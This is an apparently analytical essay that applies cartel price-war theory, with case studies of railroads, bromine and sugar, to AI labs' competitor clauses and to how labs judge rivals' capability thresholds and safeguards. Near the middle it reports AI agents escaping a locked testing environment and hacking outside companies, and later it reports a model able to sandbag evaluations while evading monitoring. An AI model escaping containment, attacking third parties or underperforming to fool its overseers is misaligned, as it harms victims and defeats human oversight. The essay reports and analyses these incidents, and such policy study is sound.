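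Ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railroads whenever the water was open. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, model a cartel that knows its demand is about to fall. Its members have less future profit to lose by cheating, so they cannot sustain the full cartel price even before the lakes open. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, add transport rates outside the cartel and shocks in the commodity markets, both of which Porter's analysis left out, and report much better estimates of demand as a result.

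Debt may also help explain the railroad cartel's breakdowns. A railroad that must pay its bondholders this month cares less about next year's profits, so in effect it has a lower discount factor. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) compares the railroads with the express delivery cartel of the same period, whose members were all creditors. The express cartel had no breakdowns. But this compares only two cartels, and some other difference between them may be the reason.

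### Lower prices in good times

Rotemberg and Saloner offer the main rival theory in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984, published as an article in 1986). In Green and Porter's model, price wars follow weak demand that the firms cannot see. Rotemberg and Saloner's firms all see the state of demand before they set their prices, so they never mistake a slump for cheating. Collusion is harder for them to sustain in booms, because a firm that undercuts its rivals can take far more business than usual, while the punishment comes later, when demand will probably be closer to normal.

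The two firms from the earlier example share a profit of $2,500 at a price of $50. Suppose they now compete on price, so a firm that slightly undercuts the other takes every customer. Each period also has a 50% chance of being a boom, with three times as many customers. By cooperating, each firm earns $1,250 in a normal period and $3,750 in a boom, and undercutting doubles either amount. If either firm undercuts, both earn nothing from the next period on.

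With a discount factor of 0.55, the future profits a cheat gives up are worth about $3,060 today. This is more than the $1,250 that cheating adds in a normal period, but less than the $3,750 it adds in a boom. To keep the agreement, the firms must lower their boom price to about $15.50, at which each earns about $1,960. The price falls this far because lower boom profits also make future cooperation less valuable, which weakens the punishment. Prices drop even though no firm has cheated, misread anything or punished anyone.

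Rotemberg and Saloner argue that the railroads of the 1880s and the American car industry of the 1950s had their price wars when demand was high. They also examined cement, which economists had often cited as an industry whose cartels broke up in recessions, and found to their surprise that cement prices tended to rise when the economy was weak. Ellison tested their theory and Green and Porter's on the railroads and found support only for Green and Porter's, but Rotemberg and Saloner's may still be right for cement and cars. Firms that could see demand and one another's output would not need the price wars in Green and Porter's theory, but in Rotemberg and Saloner's they would still be tempted to cheat in a boom.

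### Bromine: six price wars and their causes

Prices and quantities reveal little about what cartel members believed, so Levenstein read the letters, contracts and internal memoranda of the bromine cartel, which operated in the United States and Europe between 1885 and 1914. Bromine was used to make potassium bromide, a popular sedative. American producers sold it through a pool to two large distributors, Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman, who had an understanding with a German cartel to stay out of each other's markets. In the 1890s Herbert Dow entered the industry with a cheaper process. Levenstein counted six price wars and identified the main cause of each.

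| Price war | What started it | Duration | Total fall in price | Central cause, according to Levenstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | German producers cut prices to force the Americans out of Europe | 22 weeks | 6% | Bargaining |
| 1888 | The Germans believed that American firms were exporting to Europe | 12 weeks | 4% | Monitoring |
| 1891–92 | The pool's contracts expired and its members disagreed about new terms | 82 weeks | 39% | Bargaining |
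| 1902 | Dow signed contracts with distributors outside the pool | 6 weeks | 43% | Monitoring |
| 1903 | Dow tried to raise the price and the pool's distributors refused | 21 weeks | 0% | Bargaining |
| 1905–08 | The Germans retaliated against Dow's entry into Europe | 201 weeks | 57% | Bargaining |

Two of the six wars began with a misreading. In 1888, the Germans saw American bromides in Europe and concluded that the Americans had broken the agreement. They may have been mistaken, or customers who had never joined the agreement may have resold the goods. In 1902, Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman took Dow's new contracts as a sign that he would undercut them, although he had deliberately chosen distributors with a reputation for not cutting prices. Both wars ended after the parties exchanged letters and reassured one another.

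These false alarms differ from those in Green and Porter's model, where firms know that nobody cheated and fight anyway, for a period fixed in advance. The bromine producers fought because they wrongly believed that someone had cheated or was about to, and they stopped once they cleared up the misunderstanding.

Levenstein describes the price wars that came from failed monitoring as short and mild. Together they lasted 18 weeks, about 5 per cent of the time the industry spent in price wars. "Mild" fits the 1888 war better than the 1902 war, when the price fell by 43 per cent in six weeks, though the price stayed above the level she calculates for ordinary Cournot competition. After 1902, the firms began to use the price published in a trade newspaper as a common reference point to avoid further misunderstandings.

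The longest price wars were open quarrels over how to divide the profits, and the worst of them followed a real breach. In 1902 Dow promised the Germans not to export potassium bromide to Europe, and soon began doing so in secret. The Germans eventually offered bromides in New York for 15 cents a pound, half the going price, even though they had to pay an import duty of 7 cents a pound. Everybody could see who was cutting prices and why. Dow later wrote that the Germans had "a species of Queensbury rules", under which a firm that won a larger share of the market in a price war was entitled to keep it in the peace, so each side had a reason to keep fighting. They settled only after prices had reached record lows and Dow's representatives had crossed the Atlantic three times.

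Threats of price wars helped hold the cartel together, as the theory suggests. In 1897, Dow's first company agreed to sell no more than 200,000 pounds a year, although it could make over 350,000. It accepted mainly because it believed that the distributors held 800,000 pounds of bromine and would put it all on the market if the company refused. Its treasurer had warned that the company would come out of such a fight with "feathers gone, minus a leg, wings broken".

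The 1908 agreement also provided for price wars, but the firms never had to carry one out. They worked to find out who had cheated, chemically analysing bromides that turned up on the wrong continent to identify the likely producer and paying an informant to report on the smaller American firms. The offender then paid money into the other side's bank account. This resembles the payment scheme in Wolitzky's notes, which works only if the firms have separate evidence about each member. The bromine producers improved the quality of that evidence, which Green and Porter treat as fixed.

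Other industries show a similar mixture. Levenstein reports that in 1905 the International Paper Company, the dominant firm in its industry, cut its price sharply after demand fell and soon raised it again, much as the model would predict. But Illinois Steel publicly slashed its prices for steel rails in 1896 to make the other members of its cartel adopt a lower price, which it thought would be more profitable for all of them. Levenstein judges that most price wars of the period did not come from monitoring problems.

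### How the sugar refiners dealt with suspicion

Fourteen companies that refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States formed the Sugar Institute in December 1927. It lasted until 1936, when the Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal. Louis Placé, vice president of McCahan, a mid-sized refinery in Philadelphia, wrote more than 500 pages of notes on its meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. He wrote them for about six colleagues and was very frank, so they record what cartel members said to each other when they suspected cheating.

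The Institute did not fix prices or market shares. Refiners already announced their prices in public and matched each other's cuts within minutes, so a refiner could win customers only with a secret discount. The Institute therefore banned terms that could disguise a discount, such as extra time to pay or cheap storage. A refiner that sold damaged sugar had to report the sale, since it might otherwise sell good sugar cheaply and call it damaged. When the Institute formed, the gap between the prices of refined and raw sugar rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds, after allowing for the raw sugar lost in refining. The share of the price left after variable costs more than doubled.

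A refiner that suspected another of cheating usually brought its complaint to a meeting. In March 1929, American accused Federal of giving a hidden discount by loading barges without charge. Federal answered that this was what "free on board" meant. An investigator for the Institute once reported a price concession on a large quantity of powdered sugar, but it turned out to be one barrel of caked sugar. In another case, an invoice seemed to prove that a refiner called Godchaux had sold to Edgar, a Detroit broker the refiners were forbidden to deal with. Placé examined the invoice and decided it was only part of Godchaux's bookkeeping, although he still expected the sugar to end up with Edgar. The other refiners were then told of the mistake. In each case, an immediate price war would have punished a firm on bad evidence or for a genuine difference of opinion.

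Other accusations were true. Spreckels used a secret discount to take a Detroit chain store's business from a rival, and Arbuckle knowingly sold to a front company for Edgar. Typically, the guilty refiner confessed, made excuses or blamed its broker. It then stopped, and the others let the matter drop. If a refiner broke a rule openly or for a long time, the others usually broke the same rule to the same degree. For example, they matched a lower freight charge but did not also cut the price of sugar.

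A refiner was supposed to tell the others before retaliating. When Savannah, a refiner in the South, had to meet low-priced competition from the Cuban company Hershey, the Institute let its members meet such competition if they first named the competitor and the territory. Godchaux once tried to retaliate in secret, and the others objected that it had no right to act alone, whatever its rival had done. Advance notice reduced the risk that a third refiner would mistake a reprisal for a new breach and react to it.

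The selling arrangements also help explain why punishments were so limited. Refiners sold through brokers who earned a commission on every sale and had an even stronger incentive to cheat than the refiners did. A refiner could not easily tell brokers to obey the rules one day, ignore them the next and then obey them again.

Green and Porter's firms prevent cheating by accepting that they will sometimes punish firms that did nothing wrong. The refiners rarely punished innocent firms, but they had to tolerate some cheating, and secret discounts kept appearing in new forms as a result. In the South, where violations were frequent and varied, an investigator described the code as "dead in the water" in Texas by June 1929, and one refiner threatened to call for its complete suspension there. So the refiners could threaten a general breakdown, but they reserved that threat for large-scale cheating.

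They could be this patient partly because they had better evidence than the firms in the model. The Institute had investigators, audited its members' stocks and collected weekly reports on their undelivered orders. In nearly a hundred meetings, changes in market share, the kind of indirect signal that Stigler's firms rely on, very rarely came up as a reason for suspicion or compensation.

The refiners also gave up some efficiency to make their conduct easier to monitor. Large buyers in Buffalo preferred delivery by barge and asked for it, offering to pay the much higher railway rate. The Institute refused, because such exceptions could conceal discounts. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, give a theoretical reason for this behaviour. In their model, each firm's costs vary and only that firm knows them. Letting firms with low costs charge less would save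 money, but a firm with high costs could then pretend to have low ones. Under fairly general conditions, patient firms do best if they all charge the same price regardless of their costs, and they then need no price wars. But the firms in this model can see each other's prices, while the refiners had to work hard to make theirs visible.

A cartel can collapse even when its members monitor each other well. The vitamin manufacturers that fixed prices around the world in the 1990s met every three months and checked each other's reported sales against government trade statistics. The cartels for vitamins A and E survived until prosecutors stopped them in 1999, but the vitamin C cartel collapsed around 1995, reportedly because demand growth had slowed and producers outside the cartel had expanded.

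### Noise in the laboratory

Experimenters can rerun a game with a clearer or fainter signal, which historians cannot do with a cartel. They usually have pairs of people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, like Levin's example, in which cheating on a partner is called defecting. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability, which plays the role of the discount factor.

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, did not let players see each other's choices. Both saw the same public signal, which depended on their choices and on chance, as the market price does in Green and Porter's model. The experimenters varied how much chance affected the signal, and players earned less when it was noisier, as the theory predicts. A simple rule that compared the latest signal with a threshold, much like a trigger price, best described their strategies.

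The players' earnings fit the theory less well. They earned less than the best equilibrium allows when there was little noise, and more when there was a lot. That equilibrium assumes each player cheats whenever cheating would earn more, so earnings above it suggest that some people kept cooperating when a purely selfish player would have stopped.

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) used a different kind of noise. Players chose to cooperate or defect, but in the main treatments the computer switched each choice to its opposite with a probability of 1 in 8. Each player saw the partner's resulting move but not whether the partner had intended it. The game continued after each round with a probability of 7 in 8, so it lasted eight rounds on average.

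If two people both try to cooperate for eight rounds with this much noise, the chance that the computer changes none of their 16 moves is only about 12 per cent. A pair that retaliates after a single bad move will therefore usually end up in conflict. If both players wait until they have seen two bad moves in a row, the chance that neither has a reason to retaliate in eight rounds rises to about 82 per cent.

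Many of the players seem to have understood this. When the rewards were high enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not punish the first defection. Many were also forgiving, and tried to return to cooperation after punishing. Leniency is consistent with the more general theory, in which firms do better if they wait for strong evidence before punishing. The simple trigger strategy includes neither leniency nor the sugar refiners' habit of asking for an explanation first.

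Lenient players can be exploited, because a partner who knows that they punish only two defections in a row can safely defect every other round. Leniency was still worthwhile in this experiment because enough of the other players wanted to cooperate. Players cooperated much less in another version that Fudenberg and his colleagues ran, where cooperating brought the partner only 1.5 times what it cost, too little for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

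## How far does the price-war model fit AI releases?

None of this evidence comes from AI developers. Whether it applies to them depends on how closely their situation resembles a cartel's, and most parts of Green and Porter's model have a rough equivalent in AI development.

| In the cartel | Among AI developers |
|---|---|
| Keeping output low | Keeping safeguards strong |
| Secretly selling more | Releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards |
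| The market price | What a lab can learn about a rival's model |
| Weak demand | Anything that makes a careful rival look careless |
| The trigger price | The evidence a lab needs before it uses its competitor clause |
| The price war | A period of lowered safeguards |

AI developers have made no agreement with each other, but each has published a safety framework and can expect its rivals to follow theirs. Suppose a lab learns that a user got dangerous advice about viruses from a rival's model. The lab might conclude that the rival released the model without proper safeguards, and lower its own. But the user may have found a rare jailbreak that the rival fixed the next day. In that case the lab has reacted to bad luck, much as a cartel does when it starts a price war because demand is weak.

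Labs also have an incentive to cheat. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token (a fragment of text that a model processes) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival without such monitoring could do about 20 per cent more of the same work on the same chips. OpenAI also monitors training runs this way, and outsiders testing a released model could hardly tell if the company stopped.

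### Would lowered safeguards punish anyone?

A cartel fights price wars to make cheating unprofitable, whereas AI developers justify their competitor clauses on grounds of marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models with downloadable weights, though it finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available. The marginal-risk argument does not depend on punishing the rival, so if it is sound, it holds even if the rival never learns of the response.

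A clause could still deter rivals as a side effect, but the word "could" in OpenAI's clause weakens the threat. In the earlier example with 10 per cent false alarms, a two-period price war was long enough to deter cheating if it followed every bad signal. If the firms react to only half of the bad signals, the price war has to last four periods. If they react to less than about 16 per cent of them, even ending cooperation permanently does not deter cheating. OpenAI has also promised to remain more protective than the careless rival, which limits how far it can retaliate.

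A more basic difficulty is that a price war hurts every member of a cartel, while lower safeguards save every lab money. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players each choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Each earns 1 if both play safe and 2 if both play unsafe. If only one plays unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other 0.6. A player who abandons safety therefore goes from 1 to 2.4, and retaliation only reduces that to 2. With these payoffs, retaliation cannot deter unsafe play however long it lasts, because mutual unsafe play earns each player more than mutual safe play.

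The risk of disaster that builds up over the whole race changes this. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and players who have behaved alike can each expect half of a prize of 100. Two players who always play safe expect 59 each. Two who always play unsafe would expect 68 each if there were no risk of a disaster that wipes out their winnings. With that risk included, they do worse than the safe players only if it is above about 13 per cent.

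The threat of mutual relaxation works only if the labs themselves would suffer enough from the result. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make this condition precise in a model of two firms that choose how fast to advance their AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms choose their speed rather than their safeguards, but they face a similar temptation.

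This example uses invented numbers to illustrate their result. Suppose safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. A year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 80 per cent and cuts its rival's by a third, and being ahead of safety research carries the same risk however large the gap. If the yearly risk of disaster is below 10 per cent, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace together, whatever they threaten. Above 30 per cent, they can do so without any threat, because the risk of disaster is enough to deter each firm from racing. Between these levels, they need a threat like a cartel's. A firm that discovers its rival has been racing starts to race as well, and this deters the rival as long as discovery does not take too long.

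Even in that middle range, Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden development differs from Green and Porter's because a false alarm never starts a race. Its firms see each other's progress late but exactly, so they cannot mistake a careful rival for a careless one.

### When would the safeguards come back?

The firms in Green and Porter's model all know when a price war will end. None of the competitor clauses includes a date or a condition for restoring safeguards, so in this respect they look more like a permanent punishment.

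The price-war comparison is a little unfair because a lab can restore its safeguards whenever it likes. Google DeepMind removed its most open-ended reference to competitors after about seven months, and OpenAI's new monitoring shows that a company can add a costly safeguard without waiting for its rivals. But the labs have no common signal for restoring safeguards together, and the first to do so would bear the burden alone.

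### No single price to watch

Cartel members in the model all watch one number, the market price, but labs have no such shared measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers define their risk tiers and thresholds differently, test at different intervals, and leave different margins between test results and thresholds. One company's model might therefore cross a threshold when an equally capable model from another company does not. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

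Much of a lab's evidence is also private, such as the results of its own attempts to jailbreak a rival's model. In theory, a firm with only a private signal often does best to ignore it, because acting on it could start a price war. A lab that would save money if every lab lowered its safeguards has less reason to ignore its private suspicions.

The most practical solution in the theory was for firms to announce what they had seen. OpenAI has promised to announce only its reaction, which is less useful because other labs might not learn the reason for it.

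Some signals reach every lab at once. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In Green and Porter's model, firms would have responded to news this bad by starting a price war. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a different reaction. OpenAI paused its own training, its chief executive Sam Altman talked of a possible need to slow down, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could limit the pace of development. But this was a single event, and OpenAI disclosed it itself. A lab that discovered a breach its rival had hidden might react less cooperatively.

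### Few releases, rising stakes

The railroads of the Joint Executive Committee had weekly figures for years, but a lab has far fewer chances to observe a rival at the level of danger that matters. OpenAI first placed a model at its Critical level in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, more than two and a half years after its first framework. With so few releases, good and bad luck do not average out.

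The stakes also change from one release to the next. A threat deters a player only if it puts enough future payoff at risk. In the race game described above, nine rounds of safe play are worth 9 in total and the prize is worth 100, so a player close to winning has little to fear from its rival's later response. Firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model are most tempted to undercut each other in a boom, and a lab would probably be most tempted to loosen its safeguards just before a breakthrough it expected to be decisive, such as automating its own research.

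Some relaxations are also permanent. A cartel can raise its price again the next week, and a lab that runs a model on its own servers can restore its safeguards about as quickly. But nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them, and users can weaken the remaining protections by training the model further. A lab that published its weights because of a false alarm could not reverse the release after discovering the error.

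### Who gains from a breakdown?

When a cartel breaks down, even because of a false alarm, its customers benefit. In the two-firm example, a price war lowers the price from $50 to $33.33. The firms together lose about $278 per period, while customers gain about $972 from the lower price and the extra units they buy. When safeguards break down, by contrast, the labs may save money while the public bears more risk.

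Economists studied what makes cartels unstable partly so that governments could break them up. OpenAI instead asks governments, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, to "facilitate monitoring and coordination" as part of slowing frontier AI development. Cartels and coordinated slowdowns are not completely separate, though. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention to slow AI fear it would mainly protect established firms' profits.

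### What is left of the analogy

The best argument for the analogy is that safeguards can fall after a false alarm whenever a lab's rules let it act on imperfect evidence about a rival, whether or not those rules are meant to deter anyone. Anthropic hopes its own commitments on competitors will help avoid an "inadvertent" race to the bottom, so it evidently considers such an accident possible. The accident would arguably be worse than a cartel's, because a cartel's false alarms are a side effect of the threat that keeps its members from cheating. If lowered safeguards deter nobody, the public runs the extra risk and gets nothing in return.

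The same difference also makes the accident easier to prevent. Green and Porter's firms cannot call off an undeserved price war without weakening the threat that deters cheating, but a lab that learned its rival had been careful could keep its safeguards without undermining cooperation. The closer historical parallel is therefore the two bromine price wars that began with a misreading.

The best argument against the analogy is that labs may not be reacting to particular releases. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 and OpenAI's new monitoring are hard to explain as moves in a cartel, whose members restrain themselves only because the others do. Companies that have weakened their commitments have mostly done so by rewriting them. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind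 and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing conditions about competitors. Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 responded to what competitors might do in general, not to a particular release. An ordinary prisoner's dilemma explains this well enough without any false alarm.

That objection fits what has happened so far well. It is weaker for the future, because several labs still have provisions that depend on evidence about specific rivals, and their models are now reaching the levels of danger at which those provisions apply.

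### Which way doubt cuts

The provisions differ most in what happens when a lab cannot tell whether a rival is careful. OpenAI's clause requires confirmation before safeguards fall, so they continue to protect the public while the lab is unsure, and the dangerous error is a false alarm. Under Anthropic's Appendix A, the main duties begin only when there is good evidence, so uncertainty is enough to keep them from applying, even if nobody makes a mistake.

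The table shows what each company must or may do if it and a single rival each have a highly dangerous model. For Anthropic, it covers the duty to match careful competitors.

| | Good evidence about the rival | Poor evidence about the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is careful | OpenAI keeps its safeguards. Anthropic must match or exceed the rival's reduction of risk, and delay its own models if necessary. | OpenAI keeps its safeguards, unless it wrongly concludes that it has confirmed a breach. Anthropic has no duty to match. |
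| The rival is careless | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, within its conditions. Anthropic has no duty to match. | OpenAI keeps its safeguards. Anthropic has no duty to match. |

Additional rivals make both problems worse. Anthropic's duty begins only when it has strong evidence about all of its relevant competitors. If there are four, all of them careful, and it has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting good enough evidence about each, the duty begins only about 41 per cent of the time. For OpenAI, a mistake about any one rival is enough to cause a false alarm. If it has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly confirming a breach by each of four careful rivals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent.

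The two errors also have different consequences. A false alarm at OpenAI could remove an existing safeguard, but the company would have to announce the change, and the accused rival could object. If Anthropic lacks evidence, its present protections against chemical and biological misuse stay in place, and the public loses only the stronger measures that the duty would have required. This loss is much harder to notice because Anthropic has not changed anything. Thinking too well of a rival would not lead either company to endanger the public, because OpenAI would keep safeguards it could have lowered and Anthropic would take on a duty it did not have.

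Under Anthropic's approach, a rival that can prove it is careful obliges Anthropic to be at least as careful. This has the advantage of giving companies that want a safer industry a reason to publish their evidence. Anthropic describes the commitments as useful to the extent that other developers "invest in legible demonstrations" of their safety work. A rival that wants Anthropic slowed down also has a reason to publish, but one that wants Anthropic to stay unconstrained has a reason to keep quiet.

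Anthropic's duty as leader is also easier to end than to begin. If "clear evidence" of a lead means being 90 per cent sure, the duty begins at that level and might end when confidence in the lead falls to 50 per cent.

Doubt about rivals also pushes OpenAI towards weaker safeguards in its ordinary launch decisions, which take rivals' models into account without rigorous confirmation. In those decisions, a careful rival that keeps its security measures secret could look careless. Google DeepMind and Meta have set no standard of evidence for their comparisons with other models, and Williams and colleagues found that no company explains how it would assess a rival.

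OpenAI's clause may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. If the new version lets OpenAI act on a forecast, as Anthropic could until February 2026, or on "credible" instead of confirmed reports, doubt about a rival would no longer keep OpenAI's safeguards in place.

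## How can a lab tell that a rival's release is high-risk and poorly protected?

According to a brief by Williams and colleagues, a lab that wants to lower its safeguards because of a rival must judge three things correctly: that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than the lab's own, and that lowering the lab's own would leave the total risk about the same. A lab that is 80 per cent sure of each judgement should be only about 51 per cent sure of all three, if its errors are independent. The errors may well not be independent, though. Williams and colleagues warn that a company can overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors', and that commercial pressure can strengthen both tendencies.

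### Has the rival's model crossed a threshold?

A lab can buy access to a rival's released model and test it, but it can't recreate the conditions under which developers test their own models. For example, OpenAI tests a version of its model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, using the most powerful settings and the best available supporting software, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. A rival has to test the model with its refusals in place. If the model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, the rival can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer.

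Such tests tend to underrate a rival's model, which gives the lab no reason to lower its safeguards. Williams and colleagues worry more about overrating the model, which a lab can easily do if it relies on what the rival publishes. A developer's account of its own model can be incomplete or hard to compare, and it may exaggerate the model's performance.

Companies also put different amounts of effort into testing. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its recent evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought this probably had little effect on its results, but such techniques can matter a great deal. A model that solves a task on 20 per cent of its attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89 per cent of the time. If one company reports single attempts and another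 reports the best of ten, the second company's model will look far more dangerous even if the two are equally capable.

A high score can also be misleading when the company that ran the test reports it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran it on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100 per cent. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included the test's problems or their solutions, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The flaws were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra also did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A competitor who had seen only the first score could not have told whether it measured skill or memory. OpenAI added that the results came from a version with special access for cyber-defence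 work, not the version that ordinary customers use.

Results also go out of date quickly. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises, rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November. A lab that relied on an August evaluation in November would have badly underestimated the models' cyber ability.

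A model can become more dangerous without changing, because people find better ways to use it. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single test as a lower limit on what a model can do. A rival might therefore release a model after honestly finding it to be below a threshold. Another lab, testing it months later with better tools, might find it above the threshold and wrongly conclude that the rival had ignored its own rules.

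### Three companies, three definitions of danger

Even perfect test results would not settle whether a rival's release is high-risk, because companies set different thresholds. The table compares the biological and cyber thresholds that OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google DeepMind appear to be using. Google DeepMind's come from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
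|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat | Significant help for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree in making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale; a lower level covers significant but not severe harm |
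| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | Can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need, for a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | High: removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
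| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 (for known biological and chemical weapons) | The best AI models of 2023 (for new weapons) | No generative AI |

Suppose a model can guide a biology graduate through making a known toxin but can't help spread it. OpenAI would probably rate it High, because its threshold covers help with creating the threat. Anthropic's threshold also requires help with deploying the weapon, so the model would probably fall below it. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm was likely to follow, and might place the model at either of its two levels or at neither. A company that used Anthropic's definition could therefore release the model without special protections and without breaking any of its commitments, while OpenAI could still conclude that a High model had been released without comparable safeguards.

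The differences are larger for cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although Anthropic says that it handles some risks outside the policy, so a competitor would learn little from the policy about how well Anthropic protects its models against cyber misuse. Google DeepMind has a single level, at which it recommends security against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. It argues that stricter security would probably hold back innovation too much, because automated defences can adapt. OpenAI requires stronger security at its Critical level, so if Google DeepMind had a model as capable as Astra and followed its own framework exactly, OpenAI might still consider its safeguards too weak.

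AI companies' safety frameworks do not all cover the same dangers. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described this change as no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list of areas it is still researching. Its competitor clause covers only its main categories, so a rival's careless release in either of these areas would not trigger it.

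To avoid every misunderstanding of this kind, a rival would have to meet all the other companies' thresholds as well as its own. OpenAI's clause applies OpenAI's definitions to everyone, so rivals can at least read them in advance. But OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and test scores are only part of the evidence. Two companies could apply the same definition to the same scores and still disagree.

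### Doubts about their own models

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3. According to Williams and colleagues, the company said it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. It called evaluations of dangerous capabilities "inherently challenging" and said that models near a threshold take longer to classify.

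Anthropic added new protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, having established only that it could not rule out danger. An outsider could take the protections as a sign that the model was dangerous. Any equally capable model without them would then look like a breach, even if its developer had tested it carefully and found it safe.

The difficulty has since spread to other thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on this judgment.

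OpenAI took 25 days to classify Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, as of the night before, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described only "preliminary evidence" that the model "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet it. By then, experts had seen the model break out of a browser's protections to run commands on the underlying computer, and take full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

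Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk, and that its framework committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI had not yet made that determination, and it said in its own post that day that some of Astra's training was continuing under stricter controls. A rival that read both could have concluded that OpenAI was breaking its own rules. OpenAI did reach the same conclusion about Astra's level two weeks later, but in another case the preliminary evidence might not hold up.

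OpenAI could test Astra with resources that a competitor lacks, including the model's weights, a version without refusals and its own security experts. Even so, a developer's tests can miss things. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI did not report that the model does this without being pushed, but the finding makes a reassuring test result less reliable for both the developer and its rivals.

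If rigorous confirmation means the kind of evidence OpenAI gathered about Astra, OpenAI could almost never confirm that a rival's model is Critical while the rival keeps the weights private. A looser standard would make the clause usable, but would also allow the errors that the word "rigorously" was presumably meant to prevent.

### Are the rival's safeguards weaker?

Refusal is the safeguard that outsiders can see most easily. A lab can send a rival's model a set of harmful requests and count how many it declines. OpenAI reports that, of its own models, Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

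However, refusals are only one of OpenAI's layers of protection. Separate programs called classifiers look for harmful activity, and OpenAI also detects and disrupts abuse after it happens. Suppose lab A's model refuses 59 per cent of attacks and a classifier catches nine in ten of the rest (an invented figure), so about 4 per cent succeed. Lab B's model refuses 91.5 per cent, but B has no classifier, so 8.5 per cent succeed. Comparing refusals alone would make A look much weaker, although it lets through about half as many attacks. A rival would have no way of measuring the classifier's success rate separately.

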